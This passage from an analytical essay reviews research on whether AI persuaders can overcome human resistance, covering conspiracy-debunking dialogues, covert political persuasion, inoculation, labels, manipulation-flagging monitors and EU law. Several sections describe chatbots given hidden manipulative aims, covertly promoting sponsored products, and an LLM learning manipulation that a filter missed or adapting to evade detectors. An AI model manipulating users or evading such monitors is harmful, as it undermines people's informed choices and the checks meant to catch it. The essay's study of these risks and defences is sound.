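Researchers can avoid the risk to people by using LLMs as the audience. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had LLMs try to convince other LLMs of false claims, for instance that a writer had worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich. They gave the persuaders 11 strategies, including flattery, repetition, and appeals to authority and scarcity.

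The best strategy depended on the LLM. Scarcity worked well with Llama but made little difference with the others, while repetition helped with Qwen and Falcon. Each LLM played both persuader and listener in these tests, so the results don't establish that different listeners need different strategies. Llama may have been better at writing scarcity messages.

Ju and colleagues then trained three of the LLMs to choose their own strategies. For each of up to 3,000 false facts, they trained the LLM to prefer messages that had worked over messages that had failed. The table shows success rates on 1,919 new facts.

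| LLM | Own choice, before training | Own choice, after training | Best single strategy, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.0% | 30.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen | 44.4% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Falcon | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% |

Ju and colleagues describe the training as a significant improvement, and it did help in many cases where the LLM was also told to use a particular strategy. But when the LLMs chose freely, two improved slightly and one got worse. All three would have done much better by using a single strategy for every fact. The same comparison makes personalised advertising look less impressive.

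The training also matched strategies to the false fact, without giving the persuader a profile of the listener. Even a large gain would therefore have been weak evidence that a system can learn which approach suits which person. An LLM listener has no reputation, friends or way of life that depends on where a writer worked.

### Easy targets and resistant ones

A system that learns from its successes will tend to find people who are easy to persuade rather than learn to persuade people who resist. Suppose a campaign can send 200 messages to a population of 1,000. A message persuades 30% of the 200 most open people, 10% of the 600 in the middle and 1% of the 200 most resistant. Messages sent at random would persuade about 24 people. A system that learned to contact only the most open group would persuade 60, more than doubling the success rate without persuading anyone in the most resistant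 group.

The same system would gain little from finding a better way to approach resisters. A new message that worked on 5% of them, five times the old rate, would persuade only ten people if the campaign sent it to all 200. The system would also need to try each message on about 280 resisters to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% success rate from a 1% one, and nearly all of those attempts would fail. If it favoured whatever had worked so far, it would usually have switched to easier people long before then.

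A chatbot can't choose its users the way a campaign chooses whom to contact, but it can manipulate some users and not others. In Williams's therapy setting, the best-scoring way to treat independent users was to give them good advice, so training never pushed the LLM to wear them down. The gameable users hardly resisted, because they wanted approval for something they were already tempted to do. The case of users who asked whether to try something risky is closer to ordinary persuasion, since the LLM made them more likely to go ahead. But they were undecided, and nobody in the simulations was determined to refuse.

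Some systems can't improve their results by choosing people who are easier to influence. Dezfouli's adversary and the British chatbots whose replies a reward model selected had to work with whichever participants they were given. But their average results don't show whether they got better at influencing resistant people or only less resistant ones.

The incentive would also change if messages cost almost nothing, or if a campaign had already won over everyone who was easy to persuade. A designer could change it deliberately by rewarding the system only for persuading people who had refused before. The system would then have to keep trying approaches on those people, and it could learn which ones work only if they succeeded often enough for it to detect.

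## Whether resistance can be overcome or only slowed

An AI system trying to persuade resistant people would have two advantages over a human. It could look for the cause of each person's resistance, such as distrust of the speaker or an unanswered objection, and it could keep trying long after a human would have given up. If resistance has causes that a persuader can address, a persistent system should eventually succeed.

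A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that a system that could simulate someone accurately could test many arguments on the simulation, then use the one that worked best on the real person. Another commenter doubts that finding the right argument is the main part of persuasion, citing Charles Manson, who controlled his followers through drugs and power games. Current simulations are also too crude for this, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins were poor at predicting how one person's answers would differ from another's.

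### Adding reasons or removing resistance

Knowles and Linn (2004), in *Resistance and Persuasion*, retell a story by the psychologist Kurt Lewin about a child whose toy has floated into the surf. She runs towards it, but the waves frighten her more as she gets closer, and she stops ten steps away. An adult could encourage her to go on by promising her an ice cream or by holding her hand. The ice cream would give her another reason to go on, while holding her hand would reduce the fear that keeps her back.

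Knowles and Linn distinguish alpha strategies, which add reasons to agree, from omega strategies, which make people less reluctant. Alpha strategies include stronger arguments, incentives, more expert speakers and evidence that other people agree. For example, a developer who wants to win over an opponent of a wind farm could offer cheaper electricity (alpha) or guarantee to stop the turbines at night (omega). If noise is the opponent's only worry, the guarantee deals with it directly. A bigger discount might not outweigh the noise, and it could feel like pressure and provoke reactance.

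Knowles and Linn list seven omega strategies. A persuader can avoid seeming to persuade, answer objections, build the listener's confidence, distract them, confuse them, use up their resistance, or turn it to the persuader's advantage. Answering an objection gives the listener something to weigh. Distraction and confusion are forms of manipulation because they work by making it harder for the listener to weigh anything.

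Some omega strategies have greatly increased compliance with small requests. In one door-to-door experiment, about 35% of households bought charity note cards after an ordinary pitch, and 65% after a pitch that included a moment of confusion. But a pack of cards cost three dollars, and probably few householders objected strongly to buying one.

Results for firmer opinions are more modest. Knowles and Linn asked students whether paying a little more tuition would get them a much better education. Some students read a version that began with an acknowledgement that they would not want to agree. In the larger of two experiments, with 369 participants, the acknowledgement raised average agreement from 2.46 to 3.31 on a nine-point scale. It made students less hostile to the idea, but most probably still rejected it.

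### Whether resistance runs out

The idea that resistance gets used up is especially relevant to an AI persuader, which doesn't tire. It comes from the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses a limited supply of mental energy that recovers slowly. Knowles and Linn reasoned that if resisting a message takes self-control, someone who has just resisted several messages should find the next one harder to resist.

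In a test of this theory, 87 students saw a series of political advertisements. Some saw a particular advertisement first, while others saw it last, after criticising six different ones. The theory predicts that the second group would like the candidate more, but their average rating was slightly lower (about 9, compared with 12), a difference that chance could explain.

Knowles and Linn then divided the students by how sceptical they were of political advertising. The less sceptical students liked the candidate more when the advertisement came last (16.0) than when it came first (9.2). The more sceptical students liked the candidate much less when it came last (2.2, compared with 14.0). This result is weak, because each of these groups had only about ten students and the researchers report the split after the simpler comparison had failed. If it is real, repetition persuades people who hardly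 resist but makes determined resisters more resistant.

The theory has since done badly in larger tests. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Participants did either a task meant to use up their self-control or an easier one, then took a second test of self-control. The groups differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect.

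Any general effect of ego depletion is probably tiny. Vohs and colleagues' data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the size they had specified. When they included the people they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 SDs and statistically significant, but the evidence for and against depletion was about even. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) found a statistically significant effect of 0.10 SDs among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories.

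These projects tested self-control, not resistance to persuasion. *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* reports three studies, with 98 to 137 people each, in which depleted people were more likely to agree with a persuasive message but no more likely to change their behaviour. Even if that finding holds up, depletion would help a persuader only briefly. Knowles and Linn expected resistance to recover during a 12-minute travel film, so a system that contacted someone once a month could not wear down that person's resistance this way.

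### What repeated attempts can achieve

Persistence could still help a persuader if each attempt had an independent chance of success. If that chance were 10%, the probability that 30 attempts would all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so about 96% of people would be persuaded within 30 attempts.

But a 10% success rate can also mean that half the people have a 20% chance of being persuaded each time and the other half have none. The first attempt gives the same result in both cases, but in the second the total share persuaded can never pass 50%. The table also includes a case in which the resistant half have a 1% chance each time.

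| Attempts | Everyone has a 10% chance | Half have a 20% chance, half have none | Half have a 20% chance, half have a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 49% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 63% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 50% | 98% |

A persuader could tell the first two cases apart by tracking how often it succeeds with the people it hasn't yet persuaded. If everyone has a 10% chance of being persuaded by each attempt, the tenth attempt will persuade 10% of those who remain. If half have no chance and the other half have a 20% chance, the tenth attempt will persuade only about 2% of those who remain, because most of the people who can be persuaded already have been.

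It is much harder to tell whether the remaining people have no chance of being persuaded or a very small one. The difference matters little to a human canvasser, who may get three attempts, but a great deal to an AI system that could make 300.

The assumption that attempts are independent could be wrong in either direction. People may stop replying, become suspicious or rehearse their objections, which would make later attempts less likely to work. Or the system may learn from its failures, which would make later attempts more likely to work. People may also become easier to persuade after they lose a job or a friend, and a system that kept trying might reach them at such a time.

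The model also counts people as persuaded for good. Suppose instead that each round persuades 10% of the people who currently refuse, while 10% of those persuaded earlier change back. The share who agree after n rounds is then

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.10) × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

which also levels off at 50%. In fact, it gives exactly the same totals as the case in which half the people can never be persuaded. The persuader would have to follow individuals to find out whether it faced a permanent group of resisters or a population in which everybody gives in sometimes and nobody stays persuaded.

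### Conspiracy believers

Believers in conspiracy theories are a good test of whether addressing the reasons for resistance works, because many researchers had assumed that evidence could hardly change their minds. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and an LLM argued against those reasons. The effects were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 SDs. Later effects have been smaller but still substantial. Kalla cites a review of nine trials in which AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SDs.

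*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why the dialogues worked. In the first of two new experiments, 1,290 Americans rated their belief in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
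| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could have missed smaller effects from the other changes, because it could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more from the standard version.

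In the version without evidence, the AI could still use omega strategies such as friendliness and sympathy, but these achieved little without arguments. LLM analysis of the conversations linked larger falls in belief to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. These results suggest that sympathy is a poor substitute for rebutting people's reasons, although rebuttal doesn't fit neatly into Knowles and Linn's scheme because it both adds an argument and removes an obstacle.

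The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, included a control group who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message written in reply to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect after accounting for the control group. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on wearing people down over a long exchange.

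In the first experiment, belief fell even among the fifth of participants who were most convinced at the start. Among people who said the theory was very important to their view of the world, belief fell by an average of 8.0 points across the versions that used evidence.

However, most people in both experiments still believed their theory afterwards, though less confidently. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard dialogue in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. In the second experiment's control group, 1.5% did. Participants started at about 80 out of 100 on average, so a fall of 10 or 15 points usually left them above the midpoint.

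The effect was not detectably smaller for people whose friends and family shared the belief, or for people who had often heard arguments against it. It was smaller for people who thought the arguments they had heard were weak. The statistical evidence for this last difference was slight, and Costello and colleagues examined many characteristics, but it is plausible that someone who has already rejected the usual rebuttals will be harder to persuade with another.

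### Opponents of a policy

The most direct evidence that AI can change opponents' political opinions comes from its contest with canvassers and champion debaters. The latest account, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports that 48% of people who initially opposed the policy their partner was defending supported it after talking to an AI. For people who talked to humans, the figure was between 24% and 34%, depending on the group of persuaders.

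The difference between AI and human persuaders is strong evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them. The 48% is harder to interpret. An opponent who rated a policy at 45 out of 100 could become a supporter by moving six points, while someone at 5 would need to move more than 45. Some opponents would also have changed sides after an unrelated chat, since people don't always answer such questions the same way.

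The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from giving people more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than specially coached debaters. Supplying more information is an alpha strategy, used here on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages could also make resistance harder by leaving people less opportunity to think of objections.

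Tomaino's experiments suggest that resistance might also be weaker against AI because people see little point in arguing with a machine. Some people in pilot studies said that an AI could not hold a real opinion. An AI persuader would therefore meet less resistance without doing anything to reduce it.

This can't explain why the AI beat the debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The two effects might add up when people know they are talking to AI. But Tomaino's participants were discussing small matters of opinion. Someone defending their religion or their view of abortion may argue because the belief matters to them, even if they expect no concession from the machine.

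### How long the change lasts

Many people who change their minds seem to change them back. In the first experiment of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In a preliminary test in Kalla's experiment, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.17 SDs, of which 0.10 SDs (about 60%) remained three weeks later.

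*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgements were still present after about two weeks. But only 47 people took part in that follow-up, and two weeks is too short to say much about lasting conversion.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, five to ten months, before having 2,782 participants in their attitude experiments rate the same policies again in September 2026. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. These averages cover supporters as well as opponents, so they don't show how many of the 48% stayed converted.

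In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, participants received new money about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Even in the short term, a change in attitudes may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared many versions of AI conversations and found no correlation between how much a version changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour.

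A persuader could respond to this fading by coming back. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of whatever shift they have reached survives until the next one. After the second conversation the shift is 10 + 4 = 14 points, and after the third it is 10 + 5.6 = 15.6. It levels off at

10 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 16.7 points

The effect will have fallen to 6.7 points just before each new conversation. Two months after the last conversation, less than 3 points will remain. On these assumptions, a year of monthly conversations has barely more effect than three months of them.

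More frequent conversations would raise the maximum shift. A loss of 60% a month is about 20% a week, so weekly conversations that each added 10 points would level off near 49. With daily conversations, the model predicts a shift of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, because it wrongly assumes that every conversation adds as much as the first. A chatbot that has already given its best arguments will probably add less each time, and someone close to the end of the scale has little room left to move.

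The model's assumption that the effect fades at a steady rate may also be wrong. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained after five to ten months. The studies used different AI models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the effect fades quickly and part lasts.

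If part of each conversation's effect were permanent, the total effect of repeated conversations would have no ceiling. Suppose that 1.4 of the 10 points from each conversation are permanent and that the rest fade quickly enough to leave 4 points in total after a month. After 12 monthly conversations, the permanent parts would add up to 16.8 points and the temporary parts would contribute about 12.3, for a total of about 29. The total would keep rising by 1.4 points a month. Whether a persuader gains much by continuing for months therefore depends on how much a repeated conversation adds and whether the small effect that remains after several months is permanent. Single-conversation experiments can't measure either, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on repeated conversations.

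### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla's field experiment is the closest test so far of a persuader that stays with people and keeps trying. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

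This covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SDs, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 SDs, or 21 percentage points.

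The effect was small partly because many of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of them had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the platform, but 40% still never saw a mention. On average, people had three such conversations if the chatbot was arguing for basic income and fewer than two if it was arguing against it.

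Failed delivery was only part of the problem. Kalla estimates the effect on people who received the argument because of the experiment at 0.068 SDs, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. The covert messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

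Even so, users of the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Noticing an attempt doesn't prevent it from working, since people found the open conversation much more obviously persuasive and it persuaded them much more. But a system that depends on keeping its users may lose them before its next attempt.

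The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a few quiet remarks add up to a large change. It is weaker evidence about a system that argues openly and often with someone who keeps coming back, or about the years of daily reliance that Amodei has in mind. Basic income was a favourable topic for the persuader, because few people have firm opinions about it. People's initial convictions also stayed fairly stable in the Talk2AI project, where the four weekly chats were openly about the topic.

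### People who never engage

A persuader can't address the reasons of someone who won't talk to it, and experiments with paid volunteers mostly leave such people out. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose such conversations may respond differently. If only 30% of a policy's opponents agreed to talk and 48% of those changed sides, the persuader would win over about 14% of all opponents, and fewer if some later changed back.

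Some people leave once the argument starts. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people assigned to the full dialogue failed to give a final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who received a single message. The results held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind. But participants were paid to finish, so more people may leave outside a study.

People also discuss politics with chatbots less often in ordinary use than the experiments might suggest. Kalla cites Anthropic's analysis of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Kalla adds that people who do raise politics are probably those most interested in it, whose opinions tend to be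 the hardest to change.

### Testing the whole claim

To test whether tailoring overcomes resistance, researchers would have to predict who will resist, fit arguments to those people's reasons, and compare the results with those of generic arguments given to similar people. Several large studies have done part of this.

| Study | Who took part | Were arguments fitted to stated reasons? | Was there a comparison without this? |
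|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | UK adults with any view on the issue | Yes | Yes, and fitting them added 0.43 pp |
| Costello and colleagues | People who believed a conspiracy theory | Yes | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK adults, including opponents of the policy | Only as the conversation went on | No |
| Kalla | American voters, most of whom had a view on basic income | No, only to their position | No |

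None of the four studies selected people because a model had predicted they would resist. Costello and colleagues came close by recruiting believers, but a strong belief is a poor predictor of how much someone's view will change. In the British experiments, an average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants, partly because opponents had more room to move.

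The small gain from personal data in the British experiments doesn't settle the question either. The average gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring persuades everybody slightly more, or that it moves the most resistant tenth of people by an extra 4.3 points and has no effect on the rest. The second possibility would matter far more for the claim that AI can overcome resistance.

If researchers could perfectly identify the most resistant tenth of people, they would need about 530 of them in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.3-point difference, assuming that answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If they instead used a model that explained 10% of the variation in individual effects, only 22 of every 100 people flagged as resisters would belong to that tenth. The average gain in the flagged group would shrink to about 0.9 points, so the experiment would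 need roughly 11,000 people in each group, and researchers would have to screen about 220,000 to find them.

They would also have to ask everyone again several months later, and count the people who refused to talk or left early as failures. Otherwise the experiment would measure how well tailoring works on people willing to listen, which would exclude many of the most resistant.

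## Warnings, inoculation and legal limits

Warnings and training are meant to make people more resistant to persuasive AI. Data protection law keeps information from the persuader, while bans and company policies limit what the persuader may do. A system that models people's resistance might be able to get around any of these protections. Amodei expects that only comparably powerful AI could protect people, but researchers have now tested defences as simple as a paragraph of text.

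### Inoculation

Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack so that they resist the real one better. William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. An inoculation message warns people that someone will try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to defend their view. It also shows them the weakened attack and explains its flaws, so they have objections to use later.

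Current forms of inoculation, often called prebunking, mostly teach people to recognise a tactic instead of preparing them for a particular claim. In a field experiment on YouTube, researchers showed 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false dichotomies to about 5.4 million users.

Inoculation and forewarning had an average effect of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations in a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). But such figures mostly describe protection when it is strongest. In a later meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 of the 42 studies measured the effect immediately after the intervention.

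In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the protection fades. In one experiment, people read a text defending the scientific consensus on climate change. They then saw a misleading petition disputing the consensus, either immediately or days later. The table shows how their estimates of the level of scientific agreement compared with those of people who had not read the text.

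| Time between the text and the petition | Advantage over the control group |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 SDs |
| 8 days | 0.38 SDs |
| 29 days | 0.28 SDs |
| 29 days, with a second reading after 8 days | 0.48 SDs |

Among people who saw the petition straight after the text, estimates rose from 85% at the start to 92%, so the text had some ordinary persuasive effect as well as blocking the attack. The added benefit of a second reading could be due to chance.

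A game in which players spread invented misinformation had a large effect at first (0.78 SDs) but no clear effect nine days later. Videos could still work after a month. People's memory predicted how long the protection lasted better than their motivation did, so reminders should help. Even a test may act as a reminder. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study in which a game's benefits wore off after two months, but lasted for three when researchers kept testing the players.

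Inoculation may also make people reject true information. Someone who learns to dismiss every headline will dismiss all the false ones without having learned to tell them from true ones. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two studies that found roughly this pattern. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) then re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell true information from false. The large sample supports this conclusion, but Stafford points out that the experiments came from proponents of inoculation.

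An AI persuader could probably get round lessons about manipulative tactics. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments relied on large numbers of factual claims, which a video about scapegoating doesn't prepare anyone to question. A system that detected resistance to emotional appeals could switch to factual claims.

### Warnings and labels

Telling people they are talking to an AI barely changes how much it persuades them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 UK adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. A third group saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide its goal.

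Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. People learned little from the AI label, since at least 98% of each group realised that they had talked to a chatbot. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but were not noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

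Labelling written messages as AI-generated does no better at reducing their influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an LLM-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Labelling them as AI-written changed that increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 95% of those who saw the label believed it.

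Labelling a message as AI-written can change what people think of it more than how much it influences them. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI. In another study, people were more willing to act on an LLM's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

A warning about persuasion can make people harder to persuade while leaving their trust in AI almost unchanged. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text explaining that developers and users can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the text reduced attitude change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Trust in generative AI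 fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which chance could explain. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further benefit.

In absolute terms, the warning prevented only about two points of movement. But some of the movement was probably just extreme answers drifting towards the middle, the direction in which the LLM usually argued. The experiments had no group that skipped the conversation, so they couldn't separate this drift from persuasion. The warning may therefore have prevented more than 48% of the real persuasive effect.

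Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about who had seen a warning, so it could not adapt. A system with that information might begin by acknowledging people's suspicion, a tactic that made students less hostile to higher tuition in Knowles and Linn's experiments. Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them.

### Warnings about products and targeting

Warnings have worked less well in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". The table shows how often people chose a sponsored one.

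| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The 5.7-point difference that the warning and labels made could be due to chance. The result may be weak because shoppers, unlike people in the political experiments, had little prior opinion to defend. A sponsored book was as likely to suit them as any other.

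Concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive. If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book, so the openly promotional chatbot added about 41 percentage points and the subtle one about 21. A system that hid its intentions to avoid detection might lose about half its influence, roughly as much as it would lose to a good warning in politics.

Another kind of disclosure tells people that an advertisement matches their personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, report three experiments with 432 to 669 people each. Participants rated political advertisements, some of which matched their level of openness. They saw a pop-up before half of the matched advertisements. In the later experiments, the pop-up said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style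 tailored to appeal to you."

Matching advertisements to people raised ratings by 0.15 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and the pop-up warning lowered them by 0.03 to 0.06. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-up had no practical effect, but they treated any change below 0.126 points as negligible, so a warning could remove more than half of the advantage of targeting and still count as having no practical effect. The estimates suggest that the pop-up removed between 12% and 37% of that advantage, with wide margins of error. Some people may have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, since it told them that the advertisement suited them.

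### Assistants that flag manipulation

A separate AI system could monitor a conversation and warn the user when the chatbot becomes manipulative. Smith and colleagues tested such a tool, DISARM, with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. After the chatbot's third reply, people with DISARM saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked suspect replies, and users could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it.

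Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and only 3.3 points with it. But the researchers gave the tool the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so it didn't have to detect the tactics itself. When two human annotators tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and an LLM hardly agreed with them at all (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment also had no group that received only the opening notice. Since a simple warning can halve persuasion, the tags may have added much less than the 12-point difference suggests.

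DISARM also reduced people's belief in the chatbot's good intentions (by 0.84 SDs) more than their intention to act on its advice (by 0.52 SDs). Even with the tool, people offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages. They disputed what the chatbot said in 28% and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that had to detect manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or claimed to have human memories. An animated dog barked when a separate LLM classified a reply as manipulative.

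| Protection | Followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written response | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning had a statistically significant effect. Briefing people on the tactics beforehand, a form of prebunking, did not significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations. But with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. People did not need to recognise manipulation to resist it, since 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves.

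The two projects differ on how easy manipulation is to detect, probably because Poonsiriwong and colleagues scripted obvious examples. They told the chatbot to describe one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, then told the detector to look for that imbalance. Smith and colleagues designed their chatbot to be subtle.

Neither chatbot could learn from the warnings. A chatbot trained to succeed despite the warnings might learn to avoid whatever the detector recognised. The LLM in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment similarly found a form of manipulation that the filter often missed. Amodei's argument about comparably powerful AI is most convincing for this kind of defence, because a weak detector would struggle against a persuader that adapts.

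### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Suppose a companion chatbot infers from a woman's messages that she is lonely. It becomes more affectionate, says that it would miss her, and steers her towards an expensive subscription. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits this only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
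2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

If a company's AI pretends to have feelings to sell a subscription, that could count as deceptive. It is harder to show that a particular customer would not otherwise have subscribed, because nobody can observe the effect on one person. A regulator might have to rely on the company's own experiments, which could show that affectionate messages increased sales on average.

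The requirement of significant harm may be the greatest obstacle. Paying for a subscription that a user can easily afford probably doesn't qualify, but losing their savings or becoming seriously depressed might. The Act's recitals also include harm that accumulates over time, which matters for an AI companion that someone talks to every day.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It too requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, exclude loneliness from these vulnerabilities because anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a), and Article 5(1)(b) could apply if the chatbot exploited the woman's old age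 or a disability.

A company that breaks either prohibition can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Neither prohibition covers honest persuasion, so a system could predict who will resist and win them over with accurate, relevant arguments without breaking Article 5.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. The woman in the example already knows this, so the rule would do little to protect her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a duty to disclose a persuasive system's aim, and they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit because companies could misreport the aim.

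### Data protection, consumer law and political advertising

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), inferring that the woman is lonely counts as profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate personal characteristics. The company needs a legal basis for it and must tell her how it uses her data. If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop. A stricter rule covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but choosing a sales pitch would rarely count as one.

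The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions and some other sensitive subjects. Loneliness is not one of them, but a company that inferred that someone was depressed would be handling health data and would usually need that person's explicit consent.

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which runs the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the GDPR, partly because the company had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data. The case did not concern whether Replika manipulated anyone.

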